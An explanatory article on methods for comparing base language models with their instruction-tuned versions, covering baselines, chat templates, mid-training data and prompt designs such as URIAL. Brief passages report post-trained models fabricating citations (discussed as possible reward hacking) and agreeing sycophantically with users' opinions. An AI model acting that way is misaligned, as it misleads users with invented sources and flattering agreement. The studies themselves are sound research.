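# Comparing a base language model with its instruction-tuned version to measure what fine-tuning changed

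## Base models, instruction-tuned models and what comparing them can show

A base language model is trained to predict how a text continues. Instruction-tuned models, such as the "chat" and "instruct" versions of well-known models, are copies of base models that developers have trained further to answer requests. Because a tuned model starts with its base model's weights, researchers compare the two to find out what the further training changed. It may have improved the model's mathematics, made its prose blander, made it more ready to refuse requests, or introduced a habit that nobody intended.

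### From predicting text to answering requests

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the rest thinly over thousands of alternatives. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

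$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the passage. To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened them.

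A model computes these probabilities using its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A model whose weights are public is called open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can run it, read its next-token probabilities and examine its internal workings. A full comparison requires this access to both the base model and the tuned one, but developers do not always release both. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3* that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model from Alibaba, has no released base model. Their Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is "fully open", which means the release also includes the training data, the code and checkpoints saved during training.

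Post-training is the name for all training after the base model is finished. Lambert divides it into three kinds.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example requests paired with the answers developers want. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions.

In preference tuning, people or other models compare two whole replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. RLHF normally includes a penalty for diverging from the starting model, which deliberately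 preserves some of the similarity between a tuned model and the model it came from.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing its solution to a mathematics problem with the known result. The model receives a reward if the answer passes, so the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

The proportions of data used in each training stage have changed a good deal. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 SFT examples and about 30,000 prompts each for the reward model and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 RLVR prompts. In 2026, some developers train ten or more specialist models and then train a single student model from all of them. The sequence of SFT, preference tuning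 and RLVR is a fair but simplified outline of how a base model becomes an assistant.

Post-training also teaches the model a chat template, the set of markers placed around each user and assistant turn. The last marker before the reply signals the start of the tuned model's turn, a cue that a base model normally lacks.

Suppose a user asks both models, "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The tuned model gives instructions for letting the wax harden, scraping off what will come away, and pressing the rest with a warm iron through paper. The base model might repeat the question, or add others such as "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", because questions about stains often come in lists. It might also supply related context, such as a forum post about a grandmother's linen, or give an answer people would not much like, such as "With an iron" and nothing more. *The Unlocking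 Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) describes these four patterns.

The base model may still have the information. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, given the same words, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. A grader checking only for the name would pass both replies and miss that only Tülu's is a usable answer.

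### The difference as a measurement

Most of the work on these pairs comes down to a subtraction. Let $S(M;p,d)$ be the average score of model $M$ on a set of test items, with prompt format $p$ and decoding settings $d$. The effect of post-training is then

$$\Delta = S(M_{\text{tuned}};p_{\text{tuned}},d_{\text{tuned}})-S(M_{\text{base}};p_{\text{base}},d_{\text{base}})$$

The score can be accuracy, refusal rate, a measure of variety or anything else we can compute for both models. The prompts and decoding settings belong in the definition because changing them can change $\Delta$ a great deal.

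Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to base models and their post-trained versions. Overall, post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi then kept the weights fixed and changed only whether the prompt asked for citations. Asking for them sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models. It reduced fabrication in the three original base models but increased it in a fourth, added later. Across the first twelve checkpoints, the effect of asking was 47.8 points larger in the post-trained models than in the base models. Any figure for how much post-training raises fabrication is therefore incomplete without the prompt used to measure it.

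Using the same prompt for both models sometimes fails. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), prompts in the chat template made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. The study therefore used plain text for the base model and kept the template for the tuned one, and it acknowledges that the resulting gap mixes the effects of post-training with those of template handling. Decoding is easier to match. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which covers pairs from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, uses the same sampling settings for both models on each benchmark.

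### Why the shared starting point matters

A base model and its own tuned version share the same size, architecture and training up to the point where post-training begins. A gap in their scores therefore comes from post-training, from the way the experimenters ran the two models, or from chance. If the two models came from different companies, the gap could also come from differences in size, architecture, training text or date.

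In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that, across models from many providers, more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster and then collapse, such as epidemics. But capability also varied with release date, architecture, provider and RLHF treatment, and they acknowledged that the correlation could not isolate any one of these factors. They then had the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1, at 70 and 405 billion parameters, forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics. At the longest horizon, the instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's on 41% of the epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger. No such increase appeared on 100 control series with linear growth and no crash. This is much better evidence than the original correlation that post-training worsens these forecasts, though it comes from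 a single model family.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version measures the effect of all post-training, which covers more than instruction tuning. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison, which combines the effects of RLHF with those of everything else Meta did after training the base model. For most current pairs, nobody outside the developer can list the training methods used. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* notes that its tuned models may combine SFT, preference tuning and RLVR in unknown proportions, so it claims to measure the effect of post-training, not its mechanism.

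Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how they fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat. They began with public instruction data, moved to 27,540 examples of their own, collected over a million human comparisons and trained five successive RLHF versions. In one method, they generated many answers, kept the best and trained on those. They generated these answers only with the 70-billion-parameter model, and trained the smaller chat models on its output. The difference between the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models is therefore partly the effect of imitating a model ten times the size.

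Olmo 3 has a twist of its own. Its Instruct model answers directly, without writing out a chain of reasoning first. Yet Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, the sibling that does write out its reasoning, because this raised the average benchmark score of an intermediate 7B model from 44.5 to 47.8. Anyone who subtracts Olmo 3 Base from Olmo 3 Instruct is also measuring that detour. (The base end of the subtraction has complications too, since developers now often put instruction data into base training itself.)

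### Three questions

Asking what fine-tuning changed usually means asking three questions that need separate answers: what changed, how much it changed, and whether the tuned model's behaviour is new or was already available in the base model.

The changes a comparison finds depend partly on what it measures. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Qwen-3 base models did slightly better than their tuned versions at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned versions did clearly better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that involved arithmetic. The paper's explanation is that the first task resembles ordinary text and the second resembles the tasks models practise in post-training. Averaging the results of both tasks would have hidden this pattern. Other researchers look for changes inside the model. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2024), an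 early before-and-after comparison, Wu, Yao and colleagues found that tuned models recognise the instruction part of a prompt and keep conditioning the reply on it.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far the spread of a model's answers is from a target distribution when the model is asked to choose randomly. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The tuned models were further from the target than their base versions by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints for each training stage, the distance grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. These figures show the direction and size of the change, but not whether the tuned models have lost the ability to answer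 randomly or merely no longer do so by default.

Finding out whether an ability was already available in the base model usually takes another kind of experiment. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, by sampling many times or by light training. If elicitation brings out the tuned behaviour in the base model, post-training did not create it. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that this is the case for nearly everything an assistant knows. Evidence can also come from the model's internals. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text, in a model that tends to agree with opinions its users state. The relevant heads were already at work in the base model, and post-training strengthened the ones that carry the user's opinion.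 The ten heads that carry it most strongly in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly differed.

Low counts in a base model are weak evidence of absence. In the Qwen3-1.7B comparison, "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's replies to introspective questions and in under 9% of the base model's. But the noise floor was 9%, so the base model's true rate could be zero or several per cent, and a better prompt might have raised it.

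### One model assessing another

Many of these studies use a language model as a measuring instrument, and they do it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In one type of comparison, the base model scores the tuned model's text. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-Chat answer questions using greedy decoding, then gave Llama-2 each question plus the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. Over 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time. A high rank means only that the base model would probably have continued the same way from that point. It doesn't measure quality, and a false statement can rank as high as a true one.

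In the other, a third model judges the answers. Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between replies from Llama-2-Chat and from rival chat models, and randomly swapped the order of the replies to reduce bias. Such a judge can assess helpfulness, which token ranks cannot measure, but it introduces errors of its own. Naboulsi's judge looked up citations on the web, and when its searches got worse partway through the study, it began failing to confirm real works. The fabrication rates from that period are therefore upper bounds.

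### Why so many examples use Llama-2

Lin and colleagues used Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, a popular pair for this kind of comparison. Meta released both in July 2023 for research and commercial use, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with a long account of the fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues complained at the time that the tuning of closed assistants such as ChatGPT was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. The pair is probably popular mostly because the chat model had extensive RLHF training, both models have public weights, and the range of sizes suits small and large laboratories.

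The Llama-2 pair is also more than three years old. Llama-2-Chat predates RLVR, a term Lambert dates to late 2024, so results on it cannot show what that kind of training does. It was trained on 27,540 purpose-written SFT examples, compared with about 2.15 million SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. Llama-2 is still a good pair for learning the methods, but claims about current post-training need support from newer families such as Olmo 3 and Qwen.

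## Choosing the two models and checking the baseline

The difference between the two models' scores measures the effect of post-training only if the tuned model was trained from that base model, so the first step is to confirm that it was. The next steps are to check that the tokenizers and architectures match and to read the developer's account of the training in between. The base model also needs checking, because many current base models were trained on a lot of assistant-style text before post-training began.

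### Does the tuned model come from this base?

Developers usually name a model's parent in its model card, the description that accompanies the weights. Hugging Face, a site that hosts millions of models, also links models to their parents and descendants in a Model Tree.

A model's name can suggest the wrong baseline. The right baseline for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, not Qwen2.5-7B. Alibaba's Qwen team further pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on a great deal of code to make Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then tuned that model to follow instructions. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) measures a training step by the length of the difference between the weights before and after it. The further pretraining behind the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5-7B was 70 to 82 times as large as the post-training updates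 in the paper's main experiments. By that measure, a comparison with Qwen2.5-7B would mostly show the effect of extra training on code.

Sometimes the documentation is silent or vague. The model cards for Microsoft's orca-2-13b and for vicuna-7b-v1.1, an early open chatbot, say that both are fine-tuned from Llama but not from which version. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, propose a way to detect relatives from their answers alone. They give every model the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six standard benchmarks. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together. They join a model's 600 vectors end to end and multiply the result by a random matrix, the same one for every model, to get a much shorter vector that they call the model's DNA:

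$$\tau_f = A\,[\phi(f(x_1)),\phi(f(x_2)),\dots,\phi(f(x_t))]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is model $f$'s answer to prompt $i$, $\phi$ is the embedding model, $A$ is the random matrix and $t$ is the number of prompts. The aim is for distances between DNAs to track distances in behaviour, which Wu and colleagues write as

$$c_1\,d(f_1,f_2)\le\lVert\tau_{f_1}-\tau_{f_2}\rVert\le c_2\,d(f_1,f_2)$$

where $d$ is the difference in behaviour and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A random matrix may seem an odd choice, but a theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections nearly preserve the distances within a finite set of points, as long as the shortened vectors are not too short. The length they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

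To test the method, Wu and colleagues took pairs from a collection of 305 models, 83 that the Model Tree records as related and 83 random ones that they presumed unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right 92% to 93% of the time, depending on the embedding model, and its AUC (the chance that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one) reached 0.992. Guessing that two models are related if they come from the same organisation was right 59% of the time.

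These results are good, but the test was fairly easy because two models drawn at random from 305 will usually belong to different families. For our purposes, the hard case is telling whether a model was tuned from Llama-2 or Llama-2-Chat. On a map of the DNAs, vicuna-7b-v1.1 fell among the Llama base models and orca-2-13b among the Llama chat models, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these are their likely parents. If so, subtracting plain Llama-2 from orca-2-13b would measure Meta's chat tuning as well as Microsoft's. But the method uses only the models' answers, and a model trained on assistant-style data might land near the chat models whatever its parent was.

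The distance is also a poor measure of how much training separates two models. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, the first 10 examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80. If the weights are open, correlating the two models' parameters is a more direct test. Wu and colleagues object that such tests often depend on the models' structure, but that hardly matters when comparing a base model with its tuned version.

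### Matching parts and a record of the training

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a numeric ID. If two models share a tokenizer and an architecture, researchers can compare them token by token and component by component. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* depends on this to compare Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version. The two models share both, so each attention head in one corresponds to the same head in the other.

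Even official pairs can have small mismatches in their vocabularies. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Mistral's Ministral 3, Qin and colleagues found that token IDs 34 and 35 mark the start and end of reasoning in the base model but are unused placeholders in the Instruct model. A script that compares next-token probabilities by ID would therefore compare the probability of a reasoning marker with that of an unused placeholder.

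Chat templates vary more. According to *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base has the same template as its tuned version, the two Qwen3-1.7B models have different templates, and Seed-OSS-36B-Base has none. A base model that comes with a template may not have learned to use it. The same paper compared each model's response to a reserved chat marker with its response to the same characters split into ordinary tokens. All three tuned models favoured the reserved marker, but none of the three base models did, including Qwen3-8B-Base, which comes with the full template.

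The last check is to find out what the developer has disclosed about the training steps between the two models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes more than a million SFT examples, followed by DPO and then a round of online reinforcement learning. From this description, a reader can tell which methods the comparison covers but can't trace a change to particular examples. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the actual SFT, preference and reinforcement learning datasets.

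### What current base models have already read

Many developers now train base models on more than a large part of the internet. They add a phase called mid-training, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places between general pretraining and post-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on a selected mix that often includes mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instructions. Developers use the term "mid-training" loosely, and they usually release the resulting model as the "base".

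Olmo 3 is the best-documented case of a base model trained on instruction data. It was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. About 6.1% of the mid-training tokens are instruction data, and another 8.3% are "thinking traces", which are worked reasoning from models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The instruction data includes 1.45 million documents from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set of Tülu 3, which was built for post-training. That is over fifty times the number of SFT examples Meta collected for Llama-2-Chat.

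Ettinger and colleagues removed the chat markers from the mid-training data and separated the turns with blank lines, so Olmo 3 Base was trained to answer requests, but in plain text. In small trials, models trained on the markers during mid-training printed them in their answers. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43% to 0, mostly because the grading program could not extract the answers.

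Qwen2.5's developers added assistant text to its pretraining data in another way. They used two tuned models from the previous generation, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write synthetic data on mathematics, code and general knowledge. They also used Qwen2-Instruct models to score the quality of the rest of the data. The report's description of the pretraining data doesn't include the synthetic share of the 18 trillion tokens.

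It is hard to tell whether Qwen3.5-9B-Base had only pre-training. On the model card, Qwen describes it as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second label may be left over from the tuned model's card. But Qwen also states that it trained the chat markers so that people can fine-tune the model efficiently with the official template, without retraining its embeddings. The model has therefore presumably read at least some text in chat format. A Hugging Face user asked Qwen whether the model had received instruction, chat or reasoning data, but had no reply by late July 2026.

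The web has also been filling up with chatbot output since late 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output, and uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example. It doesn't measure how much of this text the newer models were trained on, and outsiders have no good way to find out when a model's training data is undisclosed.

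Developers disagree about whether this is a problem. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, contrasts two recent recipes. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia put SFT-style conversations into pretraining, the stage before mid-training. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft excluded synthetic data and filtered other models' output out of the web text. Singh favours synthetic data and argues that the names of the training stages are no longer a good guide to what a model has learned in each.

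### Which way this biases the comparison

Suppose $P$ is a plain text predictor that has never seen assistant-style data, $B$ is the released base model and $T$ is the tuned model. For any score $S$,

$$S(T)-S(P)=[S(T)-S(B)]+[S(B)-S(P)]$$

The usual comparison measures only the change from the base model to the tuned model. It leaves out any change that instructions and reasoning traces in the base model's training data had already made. If that earlier change was in the same direction as post-training, the comparison understates the total effect of assistant-style training. For example, if the base model already declines some harmful requests, the measured rise in refusals will be smaller.

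Training experiments support this. Tu and colleagues report that making instructions about 1% of the training samples greatly reduces how much instruction tuning a model needs later. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without the instruction data and thinking traces, using the same total number of tokens. Including them raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't count this gain as an effect of assistant-style data, because the base model already has it. The experiment used an intermediate version of the mix, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much the comparison misses.

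The bias can run the other way for some traits. If mid-training introduced a habit and post-training removed it, the comparison would show a large change, even though the two stages together changed almost nothing. And for measuring only what post-training did, the released base model is the right baseline, whatever its training data included.

For the broader question, an earlier checkpoint may be better. Olmo 3's developers released one from the end of general pretraining, before the instruction data was added. But mid-training also added a lot of ordinary mathematics and code, so some of the gains measured from that checkpoint don't come from assistant-style training.

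### Which pairs are available

| Pair | What is public | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat | Both models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with a long account of the tuning | Learning the methods; a base model with little chatbot text | From 2023, before RLVR |
| Llama 3.1 and its Instruct version | Both models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Studying internals; comparing sizes | Unknown amount of text from other models in the base |
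| Qwen2.5 or Qwen3.5 | Both models at many sizes, some very small | Cheap experiments; recent models | Assistant-written text in Qwen2.5's base; unclear training history for Qwen3.5's |
| Olmo 3 | Both models at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with stage checkpoints, data and code | Tracing a change to a stage or dataset | Instructions and reasoning in the base, though in known amounts |
| Apertus | Both models, with training data and intermediate stages | Repeating an Olmo result on a second open family | Weak at mathematics |
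| A base model and one's own fine-tuned copy | Everything the experimenter records | Isolating one dataset or method | Much simpler than a commercial developer's post-training |

Llama-2 is considered a clean pair mostly because of its early pretraining cutoff. Meta gives the cutoff as September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so the base model's pretraining data can have included very little chatbot text.

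Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, is one of the few model families besides their own Olmo that Ettinger and colleagues class as fully open. In their tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus Instruct model scored 36.2 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. That gap makes Apertus a poor choice for studying how models learn to reason, but researchers could still use it to check whether a finding about tone or refusals holds outside Olmo.

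Researchers who fine-tune a base model themselves know for certain which model the tuned version came from and what training happened in between. This also takes little compute. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems in a single pass of 390 updates, and each of their four training runs of this kind took between six and nine GPU-hours. The result shows what that dataset did to that model. It can't show what Alibaba's own post-training did, and it doesn't remove the influence of assistant text already in the base model's training data.

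Several model families current in 2026 publish base models. *PACUTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand the structure of Filipino words, tested base checkpoints for four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and for Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Ministral 3 also has public base models. Google's DiffusionGemma, which fills in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right, does not. Its developers started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 4, so the closest public model it was built from had already been post-trained.

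Microsoft's Phi-4, from 2024, shows why outsiders need access to the base model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the base model scored higher than Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the finished model scored lower. Microsoft says it deliberately changed the model's behaviour in post-training to give users a better experience, even though this lowered the score. Comparing the two Phi-4 models would show how large that change was and whether it affected anything else. But Microsoft appears to have released only the tuned model, which is also the only kind of Phi-4 that *PACUTE* lists, so outsiders can't check the company's explanation.

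### A base model with blank chat markers

Even a well-documented base model can fail for a trivial reason. A language model represents each input token by an embedding, a row of numbers that training adjusts. Qin and colleagues found that in Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B-Base, released in 2026, the rows for the two markers that open and close a chat turn were all zeros. Nvidia had built the model on Ministral 3, whose tokenizer uses the same two token IDs for images and padding, and the rows received no training until the Instruct stage.

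With the chat template, the base model therefore had no signal for where the user's turn ended. It wrote out the role labels as ordinary text and repeated them. It could still answer mathematics problems, but its scores dropped sharply on code, graduate-level science questions and instruction following. Qin and colleagues point out that those scores reflect the lack of a chat interface, and that using them as the baseline would inflate any measured gain. The error from mid-training has the opposite effect. They gave the base model the bare text of each problem instead.

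They also found that the markers made a large difference with the weights held fixed. They added Ministral's post-training update to the Nemotron base and ran the combined model on 20 instruction-following prompts. With Nemotron's template, 12 of the 20 answers got stuck in loops and the score was 17.9. With Ministral's markers, which did have trained embeddings, one answer looped and the score was 60.8.

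Printing the norms of the marker embeddings takes a minute and would catch this fault, but it would miss embeddings that are untrained without being zero. In the models that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the chat markers keep their random starting values until mid-training, so an earlier checkpoint would have marker embeddings of normal size but no learned meaning. It is safer to also run a few test items with and without the template and read the answers. Each model size needs its own check, since the 3-billion-parameter version of the same Nemotron base has no zero rows for its chat markers.

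## Asking both models the same question

The experimenter has to decide what text to give each model. An instruction-tuned model is trained to answer requests placed between chat markers, while a base model is trained to continue documents. If both get identical text, at least one gets input unlike its training data, which alone may lower its score. Giving each model the prompt that suits it best avoids this problem, but the difference in scores then reflects the change in prompt as well as the change in weights.

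No neutral prompt avoids this. Researchers can choose the comparison that fits their question or run enough combinations of model and prompt to separate their effects.

### Plain text for both models

The strictest option is to give both models the same plain text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 41 open-weight models, some base and some tuned. The researchers tested whether a model can track a character's false belief. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David returns, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", because David did not see the move. In other versions, the character is present when the object moves, so the right answer is the new location.

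The models did not have to write anything. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two candidate words after the passage $x$:

$$\text{log odds}=\log P(\text{garage}\mid x)-\log P(\text{fridge}\mid x)$$

A positive value means the model favours "garage". Over 192 passages, the models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for people. The base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 all got the best result, 74.5%. When Trott and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from model size, amount of training text and instruction tuning, only size had a significant effect.

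They recognised that this design could be unfair to the tuned models, which had learned to answer requests rather than continue a text. So they tested 21 tuned models again, using each model's chat template and asking directly where David thinks the wine is. They began each model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the" so that they could compare the same two words as before. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, so the original design had put the tuned models at a small disadvantage, though the highest single score still came from the plain-text version. Because the second test changed both the template and the wording, it's unclear which change produced the 2.6-point gain.

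The handicap may not be this small on every task. Choosing between two words at the end of a story is close to ordinary text prediction, which both models can do, but writing a whole answer to a request is much harder for a base model.

### A suitable prompt for each model

A common alternative is to use the chat template for the tuned model and plain text for the base model. This is a sensible way to measure how the models' behaviour differs when each is used roughly as people would use it, but it doesn't show how much of the difference depends on the chat markers.

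The easiest way to improve the base model's plain-text prompt is to turn the question into a sentence for the model to finish. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They asked tuned models which answer was correct, and gave base models an unfinished sentence to complete with the letter of the correct option.

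A stronger method is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question so that the base model can pick up the format by continuing the pattern. The examples matter a lot. Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama-2-7B and had other models score the answers from 1 to 5. A template with headings but no examples averaged 2.90, and adding ordinary examples with short answers raised the score to 3.18. Searching about 800,000 request-and-answer pairs for examples similar to each question raised it to 3.72. Their own fixed prompt reached 4.33, and the tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 4.47.

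### URIAL

That prompt, called URIAL (short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request. It opens by introducing a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with each request under a "Query" heading and each reply under an "Answer" heading. It then gives a set of general instructions, known as a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2-Chat. Under these instructions, the assistant should give helpful, honest, well-structured and engaging answers, and may decline some controversial requests.

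Three worked examples follow. In the first, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests lawful alternatives. In the second, the user asks how a detective could get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and in the third, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. Lin and colleagues wrote the replies in the style of ChatGPT. The longer ones have a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list with a short topic and details for each item, and a closing remark. The real request goes under a final "Query" heading, and the base model writes the answer.

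Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, slightly ahead of Llama-2-70B-Chat at 4.67. The same base model scored 3.33 with the simple template and 4.62 with a single example. On Mistral-7B, URIAL scored 4.63 against 4.44 for the official tuned model, and using three different examples barely changed the result (4.64).

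A base model can look far worse than its tuned version mostly because of a poor prompt. At 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 1.34 points below the chat model with the simple template and 0.07 points above it with URIAL. The 0.07-point difference is too small to be meaningful, especially with language models as the judges. URIAL's examples also display the qualities that the judges scored, such as engagement and depth. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

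URIAL is a good way to test whether a base model can act like an assistant when a prompt shows it how, but it is a poor baseline for measuring what post-training did to refusals or tone, because the prompt supplies some of both. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with the simple template and 4.96 with URIAL. URIAL includes an example refusal and a list of kinds of content to avoid, so the base model was partly copying its prompt. A researcher who used only the URIAL score might wrongly conclude that post-training had added almost no caution.

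Ordinary worked examples have the same problem, though it matters less for a test with definite answers. Eight solved arithmetic problems show the model how to lay out a solution without revealing the answer to the ninth, whereas eight polite replies would change the result of a study of politeness.

### Crossing the model with the format

The way out of the dilemma is to run each model with each format. Let $B$ be the base model and $T$ the tuned one, $p$ plain text and $c$ the chat template, and $S(M,f)$ the score of model $M$ in format $f$. The usual comparison then splits into two parts:

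$$S(T,c)-S(B,p)=[S(T,p)-S(B,p)]+[S(T,c)-S(T,p)]$$

The first bracket keeps the format fixed and changes the weights. The second keeps the weights fixed and changes the format. Running the base model with the template as well gives a fourth score, and with it the interaction:

$$I=[S(T,c)-S(T,p)]-[S(B,c)-S(B,p)]$$

If $I$ is zero, the template shifts both models' scores equally, and the effect of the weights is the same in either format. If $I$ is not zero, the effect of post-training depends on the format, so a single number for it would be misleading. Naboulsi found that a request for citations affected post-trained models far more than base models, which is an interaction of this kind.

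Maczan (2026) used most of this design in *As a Language Model* to study how models talk about themselves. The study used eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model replied ten times to each of ten prompts that invite self-description, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled two kinds of statement in the replies. Disclaimers deny or limit the model's inner life or abilities ("I'm just a language model"), while experiential statements assert an inner life ("I feel", "I wonder"). Claude also scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how much the model referred to itself.

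| Measure | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template | Change from weights | Change from template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% | +24 points | +17 points |
| Replies with experiential statements | 5.5% | 15% | 1% | +9.5 points | −14 points |
| Self-reference score | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | +0.55 | +0.63 |

The usual comparison would test the base model only in plain text and the tuned model only in its template. It would correctly show that disclaimers rose, but the whole 41-point rise would be attributed to post-training, even though 17 of those points appear only with the template. Experiential statements would show a small fall, from 5.5% to 1%, which hides two larger changes. The tuned models made these statements nearly three times as often as the base models in plain text, and the template then almost eliminated them. Adding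 the template raised disclaimers and lowered experiential statements in all eight tuned models.

How much of the difference depends on the template also varies with the prompt. When Maczan gave the models no real task and just told them to generate something, the self-reference score was 0.04 for the base models, 0.09 for the tuned models in plain text and 0.63 for the tuned models with the template. Nearly all of that increase depended on the template. On factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, the score was close to zero in every condition.

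"Change from template" is still partly a result of post-training, because a tuned model learns how to respond to its template during that stage. The design separates changes that appear in any text from changes that appear only when the template's markers are present. This distinction matters a good deal for studying what models say about themselves, because the same weights give quite different self-descriptions with and without the template.

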